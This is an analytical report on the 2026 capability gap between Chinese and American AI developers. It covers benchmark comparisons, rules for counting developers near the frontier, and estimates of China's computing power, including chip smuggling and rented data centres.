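The best Chinese model was four points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index in January 2026 and 18 points behind in December. Huxiu uses these figures to argue that the gap has widened again, but the index changed three times in between, so the figures do not come from the same test.

| Date | Version of the index | Best Chinese model | Leading model | Gap in points |
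|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Before 4.1 | Kimi K2.5 | Not named | 4 |
| 30 April 2026 | Before 4.1 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 |
| 17 July 2026 | 4.1 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | 3 |
| Late October 2026 | 5 | 46 points | 58 points | 12 |
| 8 December 2026 | 5 | MiniMax M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 18 |

The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the July gap comes from an Artificial Analysis (2026) comparison of models by score and cost. The firm's page for MiniMax's M4 confirms the 47 points.

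The index is a weighted average of separate tests, so replacing the tests changes the gap even if no model changes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In four of the tests, which make up 55% of the total, a model works as an agent on a long task. These four cover office projects, software changes, command-line work and scientific computing, which are largely the kinds of work in which CAISI had found Chinese models furthest behind.

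Artificial Analysis revised its index in June and again in September, after it had tested MiniMax's M3 and before it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both models scored 55 points when first tested, but those scores are not comparable. M3 got its 55 in June, when it was about to become the leading open-weight model, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026), and it scores 19 on the current version. Kimi K3.1 Pro got its 55 on 23 October and scores 46 or 47 on the current version. The gaps of three points in July and 12 in October also come from different versions, so the new tests probably explain part of the growth, and perhaps most of it.

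The gap grew from 12 points to 18, and the two figures are comparable because both come from version 5. The best American score rose by seven points in little more than a month, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released new models, while the best Chinese score rose by one. By 8 December, American companies held the top ten places. Chinese models had also lost much of the price advantage they had in July, when Kimi K3 cost about a third as much per task as Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points at $1.01 per task, while M4 cost $1.74 and GLM-5.4 scored 42 points at $5.08.

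A gap can widen in points without widening in months if the leaders are also improving faster. At the American companies' November pace, 18 points would be a backward-looking lag of about three months, and at half that pace, about six. November was probably unusual because three companies released models almost at once, so three months is likely too low. A proper estimate would require the current scores of American models from the spring and summer. Without those scores, the December gap does not show that the lag has grown beyond the summer's four to six months.

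The gap on Epoch AI's index often widens and narrows as the two sides take turns releasing models, so whether it appears to be shrinking or growing depends on the dates compared. By scores calculated in late May 2026, Moonshot's best model trailed OpenAI's by 6.0 points when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January, and by 9.5 when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. Kimi K2.6 reduced the gap to 6.1 points on 20 April, and GPT-5.5 Pro increased it to 7.8 three days later.

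Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025 show a larger swing, with the gap between the best Chinese and American models growing from about two points to almost nine within five months. The margins of error are about three points, so both figures are approximate. A Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 145.3, about two points below Grok 4, which the American company xAI released the same month. The leading models that Moonshot and DeepSeek released in November and December scored no higher than the Qwen3 model, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had reduced the gap to between five and six points.

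The evidence therefore supports the view that the gap narrowed up to the summer of 2026, most clearly in hacking, where AISI used the same tasks throughout. It also supports a widening in general ability in November, but five or six weeks are too short to tell a new trend from another swing. Release timing could explain part of the widening. The blogger 橘AI, who tested MiniMax's M4 for two days, had heard that several other Chinese companies had postponed their next models to January. In September, before the new American models appeared, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in an interview for *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026).

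A lag of up to nine months, as forecast in November, would be a clear break from the summer's figures. The forecast depends on tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, so it is as much about policy as about the companies' abilities. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that the lag in months does not measure how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from the developer's own work and how much from American chips and models. Two developers with the same lag today could therefore fall behind at very different rates if they lost access to those chips and models. MiniMax's head of developer relations said on 5 December that the company had found a way to expand its reinforcement learning further and that its next model, M4.1, would come closer to Opus 5.5, though he would not promise that M4.1 would overtake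 it.

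## How many developers are near the frontier under different cut-offs

By one count, two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, were at the frontier in mid-July 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) set the cut-off at 50 points on the Intelligence Index and found six developers above it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok). In December no Chinese model reached 50. Moonshot and Z.ai had both released stronger models since July, but the index had also moved to harder tests.

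A cut-off in months avoids the problem of changing scales, though the choice of tests still matters.

### The counting rule

The rule counts a company if it trains its own general-purpose models and its best released model is at most *m* months behind the public frontier. Let *s* be that model's score, and let *F(d)* be the highest score of any model on public sale on date *d*. The company's lag on date *t* is then

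lag = *t* − (the first date *d* on which *F(d)* ≥ *s*)

and the count for a cut-off *m* is the number of companies whose lag is *m* months or less. "Trains its own" means that the company does its own pretraining, so a business that only adapts someone else's open-weight model doesn't count.

A company's lag grows by a day every day until it releases something better. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. These figures use the Progress Index, a newer scale that Artificial Analysis estimates with item response theory so that scores stay comparable over time. The Intelligence Index can't supply the dates because version 5 covers only the newest models. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, stopped using it for that reason.

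### Moonshot and DeepSeek as examples

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the Progress Index. The first American model to reach that level was Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Moonshot's lag on 3 December was therefore 93 days, or 3.1 months, so it counts as near the frontier under every cut-off of six months or more.

DeepSeek takes more steps, because the starting point is V4.1-Flash's score of 32 on the Intelligence Index:

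1. K3.1 Pro has about 47 points on the Intelligence Index and 337 on the Progress Index. Fable 5.2 has 65 and 368. One Intelligence Index point is therefore worth about 1.7 Progress Index points.
2. V4.1-Flash is 15 points below K3.1 Pro, which puts it at about 311 on the Progress Index.
3. Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached at least 323 by 9 June, so the frontier passed 311 on that day at the latest. The lag is at least 177 days.
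4. V4.1-Flash appears to be at least as strong as Kimi K3, since no model with published weights scored higher in late October. Raschka's figures imply that the frontier reached Kimi K3's level on 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The lag is therefore at most 224 days.

DeepSeek was therefore 5.8 to 7.4 months behind, so it passes a nine-month cut-off and probably fails a six-month one. The conversion in the first step assumes the two indices are linearly related, which is only roughly true.

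### The count in early December 2026

| Cut-off | Chinese companies added | Chinese total | American and European companies added | American and European total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, Z.ai | 4 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon | 5 |
| 9 months | StepFun, Tencent, Ant Group, DeepSeek, Xiaomi | 9 | SpaceXAI | 6 |
| 12 months | None | 9 | None | 6 |
| 18 months | Meituan | 10 | Thinking Machines Lab, possibly Mistral | 7 or 8 |

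Raschka calculated lags directly only for Moonshot and Amazon. Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The other developers' places are estimates based on scores and rankings.

MiniMax's M4 has the same Intelligence Index score as K3.1 Pro. In the ranking that Huxiu describes, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 and StepFun's Step 5 follow in 15th, 16th and 17th place worldwide. GLM-5.4's 42 points convert to about 328 on the Progress Index, slightly above Ergo's 323, so Z.ai and Alibaba pass the six-month cut-off. StepFun is a much stronger candidate with Step 5 than it was with Step 3.7 Flash, but Step 5 may fall on either side of the cut-off.

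The best models of Tencent, Ant, DeepSeek and Xiaomi all rank below 20th. Huxiu lists Tencent's and Ant's before DeepSeek's, apparently in ranking order, but this is weak evidence for putting them in the same band. Xiaomi's model led all open-weight models, including Kimi K3, on the previous version of the index in October. Meituan belongs in the last band if its LongCat-2.0 is about as strong as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which is the same size. V4 Pro's American equivalent, GPT-5, is now 16 months old.

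Among the American companies, Meta's place is also an estimate. Its Muse Wonder Full led one of the nine tests when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the Intelligence Index in October. Even its lightweight Muse Ember outscores the best models from DeepSeek and Tencent. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scored 54 in July, more than the 51 OpenAI had reached in March. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini scores 20, about the same as MiniMax's model from June. The French company Mistral was nearly 16 months behind on Epoch AI's index at the end of 2025, so it qualifies only if it has kept pace since.

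ByteDance and Baidu are missing from the table because the evidence does not show which band they belong in. A ByteDance manager places the company clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic, which could mean a lag of five months or 15. Including both companies brings the Chinese total at the 18-month cut-off to 12.

Most of the growth in the number of Chinese developers counted comes from moving the cut-off from six months behind the frontier to nine. Moving it from 12 months to 18 makes little difference. The number of Chinese companies an agreement must include therefore depends largely on whether a developer seven months behind matters.

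### How measurement error moves the count

Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025, which include a margin of error for each model, show how much a count can change. No Chinese company met a six-month cut-off, but Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek met a nine-month one. Their best models had almost the same scores (145.3, 145.1 and 144.6 points). The first model to reach those scores was OpenAI's o3 (146.8), released on 16 April 2025, eight and a half months before the end of the year.

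Moonshot's score plausibly lay between 142.8 and 147.0. At the low end, its American equivalent was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025, and the lag was just over nine months. At the high end, it was Grok 4 from July, and the lag was just under six months. This margin of error alone could move Moonshot across either cut-off. The ranges for Alibaba and DeepSeek were even wider. Because the three companies were close together, a small change in the tests could have moved all of them at once and changed the count from none to three.

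The rise from none at the end of 2025 to four in December 2026 suggests that more Chinese companies have come close to the frontier. The evidence is weak because the two counts use different indices.

Release dates can also change the count suddenly. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, so on 10 December any company whose best model only matches Fable 5 will drop out of the six-month group, even though its models haven't changed. That includes Amazon and perhaps Z.ai and Alibaba.

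Other tests would give different counts. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extrapolated the shrinking gap between open-weight and closed models on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not trust the result, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. MiniMax released M4 on 3 December, but it scored 18 points below Fable 5.2. An average lag of nearly five months also means that many companies are close to a six-month cut-off, so small errors affect the count most there.

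All of these counts use the backward-looking lag, which does not measure how far the leaders have jumped ahead. Globaia reports that the best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 161 in April to 174 in November. That is nearly a year's progress at the earlier rate, but it did not lengthen Moonshot's backward-looking lag. A forward-looking rule gives a lower count. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 8.6 months after that model's launch, so no Chinese company would have passed a six-month cut-off on that projection.

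### Many companies or a few

The writer Mehran Gul argues that the number of Chinese developers matters more than the position of the best one. In the United States, Gul sees only three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, competing at the frontier. In China, dozens of companies produce competitive models, including a food-delivery business and a hedge-fund spin-off, and companies like these often reach the top of world rankings. China would still be near the frontier if one or two of its companies failed badly. Gul also thinks a single Chinese company may never beat the American leaders at everything, because different companies will beat them at different things.

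Gul compares dozens of Chinese companies with three American ones, but counts an American company only if it competes for first place and a Chinese one if it has a competitive model. Applying the same nine-month rule to both countries gives nine Chinese companies and six American ones, a far smaller difference than Gul suggests. "Dozens" also includes companies that are strong in one field, such as ByteDance with its video generator. A general index can miss these companies because a specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* acknowledges. For a rule about dangerous general-purpose AI, the narrower count is more useful. Gul's list of companies that maintain their own models also includes Baichuan, which has dropped out.

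The opposite view is that only companies with enough chips and money will stay close to the frontier. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will each end 2026 with more than 36 times DeepSeek's computing power. It argues that this advantage now reinforces itself, because a company that can run more AI agents can do more research, which gives it better agents. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's model development work in February and 26% in August.

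The gaps between Chinese developers appear to be widening. Artificial Analysis reported that in late April the best models of Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek were within two points of one another on the Intelligence Index. By December, 15 points separated MiniMax from DeepSeek, almost as many as separated MiniMax from Fable 5.2. These numbers probably overstate how much the field has spread out, because the newer tests exaggerate differences among these models and DeepSeek's entry is a relatively small model. Still, DeepSeek ranked ninth in the world in January and is now outside the top twenty.

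But MiniMax improved despite a shortage of chips. IT之家 reports that its score rose from 19 with M3 to 47 with M4. Such a large jump within half a year makes it risky to rule out any company based on its last model.

Turnover among these developers has favoured companies with money. Baichuan and 01.AI, the two "little tigers" that gave up, were start-ups without another large business to pay for their models, whereas the notable newcomers since then, Xiaomi, Meituan and Ant, all have one. These newcomers have kept the number of developers from falling much, even though staying near the frontier has become more expensive.

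The remaining start-ups have no rich parent company to fund them, so they have partly turned to the stock market. Z.ai and MiniMax are already listed, and Moonshot and StepFun have reportedly been preparing to list. Listings let more companies survive for longer than they could on private money alone. But if investors lost faith in valuations as high as Z.ai's, several developers could run short of money at the same time.

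Consolidation can also happen through ownership, without a merger. At least six of the nine Chinese companies within nine months of the frontier are Alibaba, Tencent or companies in which one of them has a stake, such as Moonshot, Ant, DeepSeek and StepFun. Minority owners can't simply order a developer to stop, but they could help a government that wanted to slow several developers at once.

Gul is probably right about the nine- and 18-month counts. Published methods keep making last year's frontier performance cheaper to reach, and several large Chinese companies can afford it. The six-month count is more likely to shrink, because staying within six months of the frontier means paying for a new generation of models every few months.

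### Running a model and building the next one

Open-weight releases let far more people run a strong model, but they add few companies to the count of developers near the frontier. The number of users is also a poor measure of a model's strength. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking to be the best Chinese model at the time, but it had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its own.

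Building the next model takes a large cluster of chips, trillions of tokens of data, and engineers who can keep a training run going for weeks. Few of the businesses that use Qwen or Kimi have any of these.

The counting rule leaves out companies that only train other developers' base models further, even though they could make a model more dangerous or remove its safeguards. Such a company could start from a good open-weight model and make a stronger one with a fraction of the computing power needed to train one from scratch. Moonshot turned K3 into K3.1 Pro with reinforcement learning alone, and K3's weights are public, so another company could in principle have tried the same. MiniMax's reinforcement learning for M4 took a fifth as much computing power as its pretraining. These companies still depend on others for each new base model. If the ten or twelve Chinese developers and their American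 counterparts stopped pretraining, people could go on running and improving the models already published, but the gains would depend on how much further reinforcement learning can improve an old base model.

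## How much computing power Chinese developers have

Pretraining a new base model takes thousands of AI chips, and improving and running it takes more. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese users had access to as much computing power as about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips in the spring of 2026. The 90% range is 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI put the world total at 20 million, which makes the Chinese share about 14%.

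Analysts convert a chip to *H100-equivalents* by dividing its maximum 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. This ignores memory, software and the links between chips. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at running finished models.

ChinaTalk added up four channels:

| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Basis of the estimate |
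|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Company filings and Epoch AI's sales data |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Shipments that chipmakers report |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Simulation from reported cases |
| Rental in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation from known data centres |

The figures for smuggling and rental are much less certain than the other two, and together they make up half the total. Epoch AI used customs records instead and got a similar result for chips inside China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the computing power sold since 2022 at about 10%, including Chinese chips, and the American share at 72%. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's figure for China would be 9%.

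### Legal purchases

Nearly half of the legally imported computing power came from about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia sold in China until April 2025. Another quarter came from 116,000 H800s, the type of chip DeepSeek used to train V3.

Legal imports have been small since then. Washington began allowing sales of the H200, a stronger chip, in December 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026. American conditions slowed the shipments, and Beijing was reportedly reluctant to buy, according to *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (China Money Network, 2026).

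This contradicted at least one forecast, that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, with a range of 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the central estimate equals about 800,000 H100s. Legal H200s were forecast to supply about 60% of this, or 480,000, which was far too high compared with Grunewald's figure of 40,000. Huawei was forecast to supply about 25%, or 200,000, which now looks far too low.

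### Huawei and the shortage of memory

Huawei supplies more than three quarters of the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's count. Alibaba's T-Head is a distant second, with about 470,000 chips, together equivalent to 70,500 H100s. Huawei has also overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power by rated performance, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Smuggled chips might reverse that order, since Nvidia is behind Huawei in ChinaTalk's figures for legal sales but ahead when smuggled chips are included.

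Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In its September 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei is thus making about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with about a seventh of the computing power per chip on average, so its total is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Under the assumptions most favourable to Huawei within Epoch's margins of error, the share rises only to 6%.

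By this measure the new chip is weaker than Huawei's older 910C, which Cottier and Bye (2026) rate at 0.76 of an H100 in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic). For the 950, Huawei relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose process is less advanced. Huawei made the 950's dies about 40% smaller, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect.

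Memory limits production even more than the processors do. AI chips normally use stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China's main supplier, CXMT, has only begun to make in quantity. Epoch AI estimates where the memory for this year's chips comes from:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type that Chinese factories can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
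| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei has adapted by using slower memory in the 950PR, a chip for processing prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little movement of data. It uses the scarce HBM in the 950DT, which generates the answers, because that chip has to read much of the model from memory for each new token.

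If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's. By then memory would no longer be the only serious limit. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from about three times Huawei's to nine times.

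The rating also overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in training. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Huawei Ascend chips when running a model, and eight to ten when training one. Training involves more arithmetic and requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

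### Smuggled chips

Smugglers don't publish accounts, so estimates depend on the few cases that come to light. The think tank CNAS (2025) put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents for all smuggling to the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations of the same quantity:

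- One starts outside China. Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion or disappearance of about 157,000 chips, worth 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI makes a deduction for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales the result up on the assumption that only about a quarter of diversion comes to light. The median is 530,000.
- The other starts with the sellers inside China. It multiplies their number (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each one sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median is 700,000.

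Both calculations use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the range of results. Epoch AI then averages their draws, giving more weight to the first calculation because it starts from specific cases.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is lower mainly because ChinaTalk assumes that fewer of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. The two estimates are closer in number of chips, at 378,000 and 466,000.

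The allegations come mostly from two cases. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI counts as 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the second, Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia servers, and could not find about 50,000 of its chips, equivalent to 111,000 H100s. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the two companies are right, the alleged total falls by about two fifths, though Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that none of these chips reached China.

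Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that does not depend on police or reporters. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This is compatible with Epoch AI's figure of 660,000, since Malaysia is only one route, but ordinary servers and differences in bookkeeping could explain part of the gap.

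*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel et al., 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts for the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China, not counting chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this into as many as 1.5 million chips. Grunewald notes that the servers in the Supermicro case would need more than 100 megawatts. At the same power per H100-equivalent, 1.5 gigawatts could supply at most about two million H100-equivalents.

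SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts would be above the top of Epoch AI's range, partly because Epoch's estimate stops at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds a trade discrepancy of at least $11 billion for 2026. It argues that servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia, at an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, are too expensive to be ordinary ones. At the Supermicro prices, $11 billion would buy about 600,000 H100-equivalents. But the 1.5 gigawatts comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't check it. Epoch AI's lower estimate is the better one for the period it covers, and smuggling probably grew in 2026.

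### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can also rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet. This was generally legal until the American rule of November 2026. The data centre's owner could buy Nvidia's best chips if neither it nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

ChinaTalk estimated this channel from data centres that Chinese companies are known to use. The largest uncertainty concerns a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. The estimate also includes sites that Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia and an allowance for undiscovered sites.

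King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a wider range, from 670,000 to nine million H100-equivalents. The lower limit adds up the rentals that journalists have reported. The upper limit is nearly all the computing power on the rental market. To get the upper limit, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted sales to China and to companies that rent nothing out, which left 16 million. King then subtracted about five million that served the leading American AI laboratories, and further deductions left nine million. King thinks the true number is close to the lower limit.

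The delay in communicating with distant data centres is a weak reason to doubt that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk cites it. Training requires fast links among the chips in a cluster, but the engineers who start the run can be on another continent. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad are probably a greater obstacle. The rented chips are among the most modern available to Chinese companies, so renting may matter more for training than its share of their total computing power suggests.

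### Later totals and a check from demand

By October 2026 the national total had risen to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as reported in ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Rented chips still accounted for about one million of that total, so the increase was in chips inside China, which rose from 1.8 million in ChinaTalk's count to 3.6 million.

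Other estimates can explain most of that increase, if all of them are correct. Epoch AI's figure for smuggling adds 200,000 to ChinaTalk's. Huawei's output for 2026 adds up to 900,000, and the trade discrepancy that SemiAnalysis found adds perhaps 600,000. Together these bring the stock inside China to about 3.5 million. The institute also forecast a total of 8.8 million for 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. That forecast came before the November rule on remote access, so the rental figure may now be much too high.

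A second ChinaTalk article tried to confirm the spring total by estimating how much computing power Chinese users need:

1. Running models for users keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy.
2. Chips that serve users are active about 55% of the time, so this takes 431,000.
3. Training requires another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
4. Only 20% of all the chips in China are working at any moment, so the country has 2.8 million.

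The result matches the first article's almost exactly, but it depends on the last step, which assumes that only 20% of chips are in use. At 30% the estimate would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million. The assumption also fits poorly with the shortages that Tencent and MiniMax describe, even though some chips are always in transit or awaiting installation.

Estimates of demand also go out of date quickly, so the supply-side counts are better evidence. ChinaTalk assumed that an H100 processes about 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, Tencent's WorkBuddy, which processed 100 trillion tokens a day in November, would need more than five million H100s, more than China has. Cunningham's figures for DeepSeek's V4-Flash on Huawei hardware imply that 100,000 to 150,000 Ascend chips could handle the same number of tokens.

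### What a single company has

No Chinese developer publishes its stock of chips. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers use chips that belong to someone else, so ownership records don't show how much computing power each developer has. Order-of-magnitude estimates are still possible.

DeepSeek's founder told investors in July that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, according to a leaked transcript that Cunningham analyses. He compared them to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which would be about 10,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek also has an unknown number of Nvidia chips. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had used thousands of smuggled ones, which Nvidia called far-fetched. OpenAI and Anthropic are each estimated to end 2026 with more than 36 times DeepSeek's computing power. If each of them has two or three million H100-equivalents, DeepSeek has at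 most roughly 80,000.

Alibaba has much more computing power. Besides the chips from T-Head, some of which go to other customers, it rents Nvidia chips from Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 between 2023 and November 2025. If all of Megaspeed's chips resembled those missing from the audit, they would match the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, but Alibaba shares them with other Chinese companies. Alibaba's total is therefore probably equivalent to the low hundreds of thousands of H100s.

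ByteDance is probably in the same range or above it, because of the Johor cluster and its own spending. Chip supply limits it more than money does. Its managers discussed spending $70 billion in 2026. Half of that would buy 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each, but Huawei is making only 1.5 million AI chips of all kinds this year.

The five million H100-equivalents that King attributes to the leading American laboratories are more than all of China had in October, even counting rented chips. xAI alone had about 660,000 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

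Individual data centres show a similar difference. Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings can use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably filled them. They estimated the site's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

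### Training compute of individual models

Individual models differ less in training compute than companies do in their stocks of chips. The estimates for 2026 models assume six operations per active parameter per training token. Most Chinese developers haven't disclosed their token counts, so several entries in the table are based on the count for LongCat-2.0, which Cunningham puts at about 35 trillion.

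| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | Outside estimate |
| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | About 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimate |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 (preview) | About 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 49 billion active parameters, assumed tokens |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | About 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 48 billion active parameters, disclosed tokens |
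| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.2 to 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 104 billion active parameters, assumed tokens |
| MiniMax M4 | December 2026 | About 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 66 billion active parameters, assumed tokens, plus 20% for reinforcement learning |

Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3 took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, while the formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁵. If Moonshot used twice as many tokens as assumed, both figures would double. Even so, K3 probably took about five times as many operations as K2 Thinking, which came out eight months earlier.

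K3 was trained with roughly a quarter of 10²⁶ operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶. The final training run of a leading Chinese model may therefore be only a few times smaller than that of an American one. The gap between the countries is much larger, as the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. American companies can use most of the extra computing power for work other than the final run, such as experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

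Chinese hardware could handle a final training run of K3's size. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pretrain such a model in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days, while the same number of Nvidia GB300s would take about five days. Meituan has already trained a smaller model on 50,000 Chinese chips. It said each chip had less memory than an H800, which suggests they were Huawei's older 910B or something similar.

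The final training run may use a fifth or less of the computing power needed to develop a new model. Developers first test designs and data mixtures on smaller models, and many of these tests yield nothing they can use. A company therefore needs a large cluster for most of a year, not just for the seven weeks of the final run.

### Many developers sharing a limited stock

The 128,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk set aside for training have to serve about 20 organisations, including five large companies, ten smaller developers and five state or military bodies. They also have to train video models and simulate traffic for self-driving cars. ChinaTalk puts the total work at about 298 million H100-hours a year.

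An equal share for each developer would be about 15 million H100-hours. At 40% of the chip's maximum speed, that is just enough for one final training run the size of K3's, with nothing left for experiments. If the final run uses a fifth of a project's computing power, the national total would be enough for about four such projects a year.

These numbers are probably too low now. ChinaTalk based them on DeepSeek's V3, a much smaller model from 2024, and at least four Chinese companies released models with more than a trillion parameters in 2026. But dividing computing power among companies has the same effect with larger compute budgets. Each company repeats much of the others' pretraining and can run fewer experiments than one company with the combined stock. A failed run also takes up a larger part of a small developer's year. Published methods and further training of existing base models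 reduce the duplication.

Pooling chips would help Chinese developers less than one might expect from the national total. Chips from Huawei, Cambricon and Nvidia use different software, number formats and communication systems, so engineers can't easily combine them in one training run. Developers can still use mixed chips for experiments and for serving users, which frees clusters of a single chip type for pretraining. Smuggled chips are harder to gather into such clusters because many arrive in small lots. One seller told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

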